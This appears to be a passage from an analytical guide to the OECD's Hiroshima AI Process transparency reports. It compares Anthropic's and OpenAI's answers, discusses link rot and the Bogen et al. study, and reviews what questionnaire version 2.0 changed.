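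The 2025 reports first appeared at transparency.oecd.ai, at addresses ending in a long code, and the appendix by Bogen and colleagues lists 24 of them. The same reports now have numbered pages on oecd.ai. The old site's front page was still online in May 2026, but links to individual reports may not work. If a citation also gives the organisation, the reporting period and the version of the questionnaire, readers can still find the report in the table when a link fails.

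The old and new copies of Anthropic's report contain the same answers but different dates. The old PDF gives the publication date as 22 April 2025 and the reporting period as "2025", while the current page gives 15 April and Q2 2025. This supports the view that the portal's current dates for the first round are submission dates. The PDF's date is also good evidence that the first reports were published on 22 April, as CAIDP says. Rakuten's report is dated one day later, but the OECD may have added it to the reports already online.

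### What a report page contains

A version 1 page starts with the organisation's name, the date and time, and the reporting period. The seven sections follow, with each of the 39 questions, numbered 1a to 7d, given in full above its answer. Each section ends with a field for further comments and supporting documents, which shows "No answer provided" if left empty. Anthropic left all seven of these fields empty, while OpenAI used the one in section 3 to link to 12 system cards and addenda.

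Apart from the yes-or-no question 1d, the answers are free text, and some don't make sense on their own. For example, OpenAI's answer to 1f, on outside experts, refers the reader to 1c, on testing. About a third of the first 24 reports relied on cross-references like this, according to Bogen and colleagues. A spreadsheet of the answers to one question will therefore include some that only refer the reader to another question.

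### Anthropic and OpenAI on the same two questions

Anthropic and OpenAI submitted their first reports nine minutes apart on 15 April 2025. Both develop large general-purpose models, so comparing their reports is about as fair as any comparison in the first round. In question 1a, the OECD asks how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, including "unreasonable" ones, and in question 2c, when and how testing takes place in secure environments.

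| Question | Anthropic's answer | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Classifying risks | Refers to "Risk Identification" on its Transparency Hub | Describes two capability levels, three classes of risk and eight areas of concern |
| 2c. Secure testing | Refers to "Security During External Testing" on its Transparency Hub | Lists three situations in which it uses secure environments, and the controls it applies there |

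OpenAI's answer to 1a starts with the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that scores "High" for a dangerous capability or further develops one that scores "Critical". For risks in general, the company weighs likelihood and impact, then classifies each risk as acceptable, in need of mitigation, or unacceptable. Its concerns include help with cyber or biological attacks, privacy, fairness and misuse by third parties.

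In its answer, OpenAI explains how it organises the subject but does not define "High" or "Critical" or give a figure for its risk tolerance. It also refers to "unacceptable" risks where the OECD asked about "unreasonable" ones, and does not explain whether the two terms mean the same thing.

In its answer to question 2c, OpenAI says it uses secure environments particularly for unreleased models, tests with sensitive data, and red-team exercises that could leak. Only approved users have access, and the company logs and monitors activity. It does not say how much of its testing meets these conditions.

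Anthropic's two answers are single sentences that refer the reader to the Transparency Hub, a part of its website where it describes its voluntary commitments. Of the 39 answers in the company's report, 33 refer to Anthropic's own pages and add little or nothing. Only two give a full explanation in the report itself, one on staff training and the other on how users know they are talking to an AI.

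The hub contains substantial information. In the version of 23 July 2026, Anthropic states that two people must approve access to its models ("two-party controls"), that it checks each user's access, and that users need multifactor authentication. Internal evaluations run on its own infrastructure. Outside evaluators connect through a software interface, and those who are eligible have settings that prevent storage of the content. This is at least as specific as OpenAI's answer to the same question. However, this version dates from 15 months after the report, and the hub page does not show which parts were there in April 2025.

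### When the linked page changes

The page linked in Anthropic's 2025 report has changed in ways that affect the answers. The link still leads to the right page, so a check for dead links would miss the change.

Some of the changes are harmless. "Security During External Testing" is now "Cybersecurity During External Testing", and most readers will find it. The answer to 1a is more of a problem, because someone who follows the old link to learn how Anthropic classified risks in spring 2025 will get a later scheme. The section on identifying risks now draws partly on Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offence, weapons, sabotage, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anthropic published that framework in December 2025, so it cannot have been part of the April answer. Anthropic also revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks,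 in February 2026.

Anthropic's 2025 report no longer seems to lead to any statement about a programme for detecting insider threats, meaning theft or sabotage by an organisation's own staff. Question 2g covers such programmes, and Anthropic answered by pointing to a section called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". That section is now called "Cybersecurity Safeguards", and its eight items do not mention insiders. Anthropic may well still have such a programme.

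Readers can recover some of the older text from a copy of the hub page, dated 19 November 2024, that Anthropic keeps on its site. That copy is from five months before the report, so it may differ from what readers saw in April 2025. The OECD publishes only the answers, not the pages they refer to, so anyone relying on an answer with a link should also save the linked page.

OpenAI's report has the same weakness to a lesser degree. It contains dozens of links, but most add detail to answers that make sense without them. The main exception is the Preparedness Framework, which readers need to understand what "High" and "Critical" mean.

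Anthropic has a reasonable case for its approach. It says the voluntary frameworks it has joined overlap considerably, and each section of its hub lists the commitments it relates to, including the Hiroshima code. One current page is easier to maintain than separate reports that gradually become inconsistent, and a customer choosing a supplier today probably prefers it. It is much less useful to a researcher who wants to see what changed between 2025 and 2026, or to anyone who wants to hold the company to its past statements.

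### What Bogen and colleagues found across 24 reports

A January 2026 study by Bogen and colleagues, a joint project of the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, shows how far these differences extend. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed developers, deployers, civil society groups and people who had helped design the framework.

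The study's strongest part is its reading of the reports, which anyone can check against the originals. The survey is weaker evidence because its respondents came through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group. The study also gives almost no figures from the answers. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

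Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all submitted reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the study's ten authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it was published. The authors disclose both facts. They criticize large companies directly, so these ties probably did not soften their criticism much.

The reports range from 9 pages (the consultancy Data Privacy and AI) to 60 (Microsoft). They total 500 pages, and half have 17 pages or fewer. All nine Japanese reports are between 10 and 18 pages long. Length is a poor guide to substance. TELUS Digital's report is the second longest, at 43 pages, although the company marked several sections as not applicable. The OECD's questions also take up much of a short report such as Anthropic's.

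The organisations also differed in what they described. Thirteen wrote about company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Eight answered mostly as developers and six mostly as deployers, while the other ten mixed the two or took another approach. So one report may answer a question for a single model, while another answers it for a whole company.

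A third of the organisations used links heavily. Some linked to extra detail, while others, such as Anthropic, gave a link instead of an answer. Larger firms used links more often because they already had public documents to link to. Bogen and colleagues note that the companies under the closest public scrutiny, with the most staff to write answers, sometimes gave less detail than small ones. Smaller developers wrote more directly but tended to say little about governance, and some of their reports were partly promotional.

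Few reports contained measurements that would show whether a practice works, such as error rates or benchmark results. In its answer on testing, for example, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside red-teamers, speaking 45 languages, tested its model GPT-4o before launch. The answer does not include how often the testers got the model to misbehave or how much the later fixes helped.

Most organisations also did not clearly distinguish their existing practices from those they were planning or piloting. Bogen and colleagues blame the questionnaire for part of the vagueness, because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" A company could answer these truthfully without describing its methods.

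### The case for flexible answers

The format was deliberately loose. Bogen and colleagues argue that a uniform form could be irrelevant, impossible to complete or misleading for some organisations, and that open questions let firms of different sizes and roles take part. A consultancy that trains no models, for example, has nothing to enter in a table of model evaluations. If the OECD had required such a table, it would probably have received fewer reports, and some of the extra detail would have been filler.

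Flexibility can also burden the companies. Some people told Bogen and colleagues that deciding what to include took time and could discourage organisations, particularly small ones without policy staff.

The argument from diversity is convincing for a preparatory school and Microsoft, which could hardly answer in the same detail. But it does not explain why two developers of the same kind of model gave such different answers to 2c. The OECD could ask large developers for more uniform answers without excluding organizations that lack the means to give them. As a modest first step, Bogen and colleagues suggest that organizations put the information in the form itself, even if they copy and paste it from a website, and briefly explain what each link contains.

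### What version 2.0 improved

Governments had noticed that the reports were hard to use. In the *2025 Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration*, issued in Montréal on 9 December, the G7 (2025) encouraged the OECD to "explore opportunities" to increase participation by providing guidance that would help people "easily understand the published reports". CAIDP's summary describes this as a request to make the reports easier to understand, which is slightly too strong, because the ministers asked for guidance for readers and not for changes to the reports.

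The OECD (2026) went further in May, when it launched the more structured questionnaire. It has since published two posts on the second-round answers, which give an overview of the whole group but are not a guide to reading an individual report.

The OECD presents the tick-boxes as a way to count reported practices, and its post of 1 December gives an early example about AI agents. The OECD found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks agents bring, and 16 describe how they deal with agents when managing risk over a system's life. Eight assess the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach, not just the underlying model. One of these eight is a micro-enterprise that examines each AI tool for "which connectors and tools it can reach".

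These figures are real progress, because the OECD could not have produced them reliably from version 1. But they count what organisations reported, and actual practice could be better or worse. An organisation that checks agents in only one department can report the same practice as one that checks all its agents, and nobody verifies either statement. Some of the six organisations without agent-specific practices may cover agents adequately under their general risk procedures. The 26 organisations also range from users of a handful of internal research agents to a company with agent features across thousands of product releases, yet each counts once.

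Comparisons with 2025 would also be misleading, because version 1 had no question about agents. OpenAI mentioned in its first report that it monitored its agents in real time, but other companies may have done the same without reporting it. A rise in reported agent controls between the two rounds could come entirely from the new question.

Bogen and colleagues made several requests that readers can check against version 2.0 and the portal. The OECD had received similar suggestions from participants in 2025, so it may have made some of these changes anyway.

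| Request in January 2026 | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Filter reports by role, such as developer or deployer | Not met, although version 2.0 reports state the role |
| Filter by size of organisation | Not met |
| Filter by question or topic | Not met |
| Match questions to different roles | Met |
| Combine structured and open questions | Met |
| Include more quantitative measures | Partly met, with a field for naming tools and metrics |
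| Separate current practices from plans | Partly met, with a "Not currently implemented" option for agent controls |
| Show which parts had an independent audit, who did it and what they found | Not among the changes the OECD announced, and not shown in the table |

The OECD has improved the form more than the portal. A filter by role should be fairly easy to add, since every version 2.0 respondent ticks its roles at the start. The OECD also has at least some information on respondents' size, because its post on agents identified a micro-enterprise. For now, a hospital that wants to see how other deployers control their agents has to open the reports one at a time.

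Companies would need to disclose more about their audits. In its 2025 report, OpenAI says that an independent third party reviews its security at least once a year, but it does not name the auditor or give any findings. With those details, a customer could ask the auditor or the company about a particular result.
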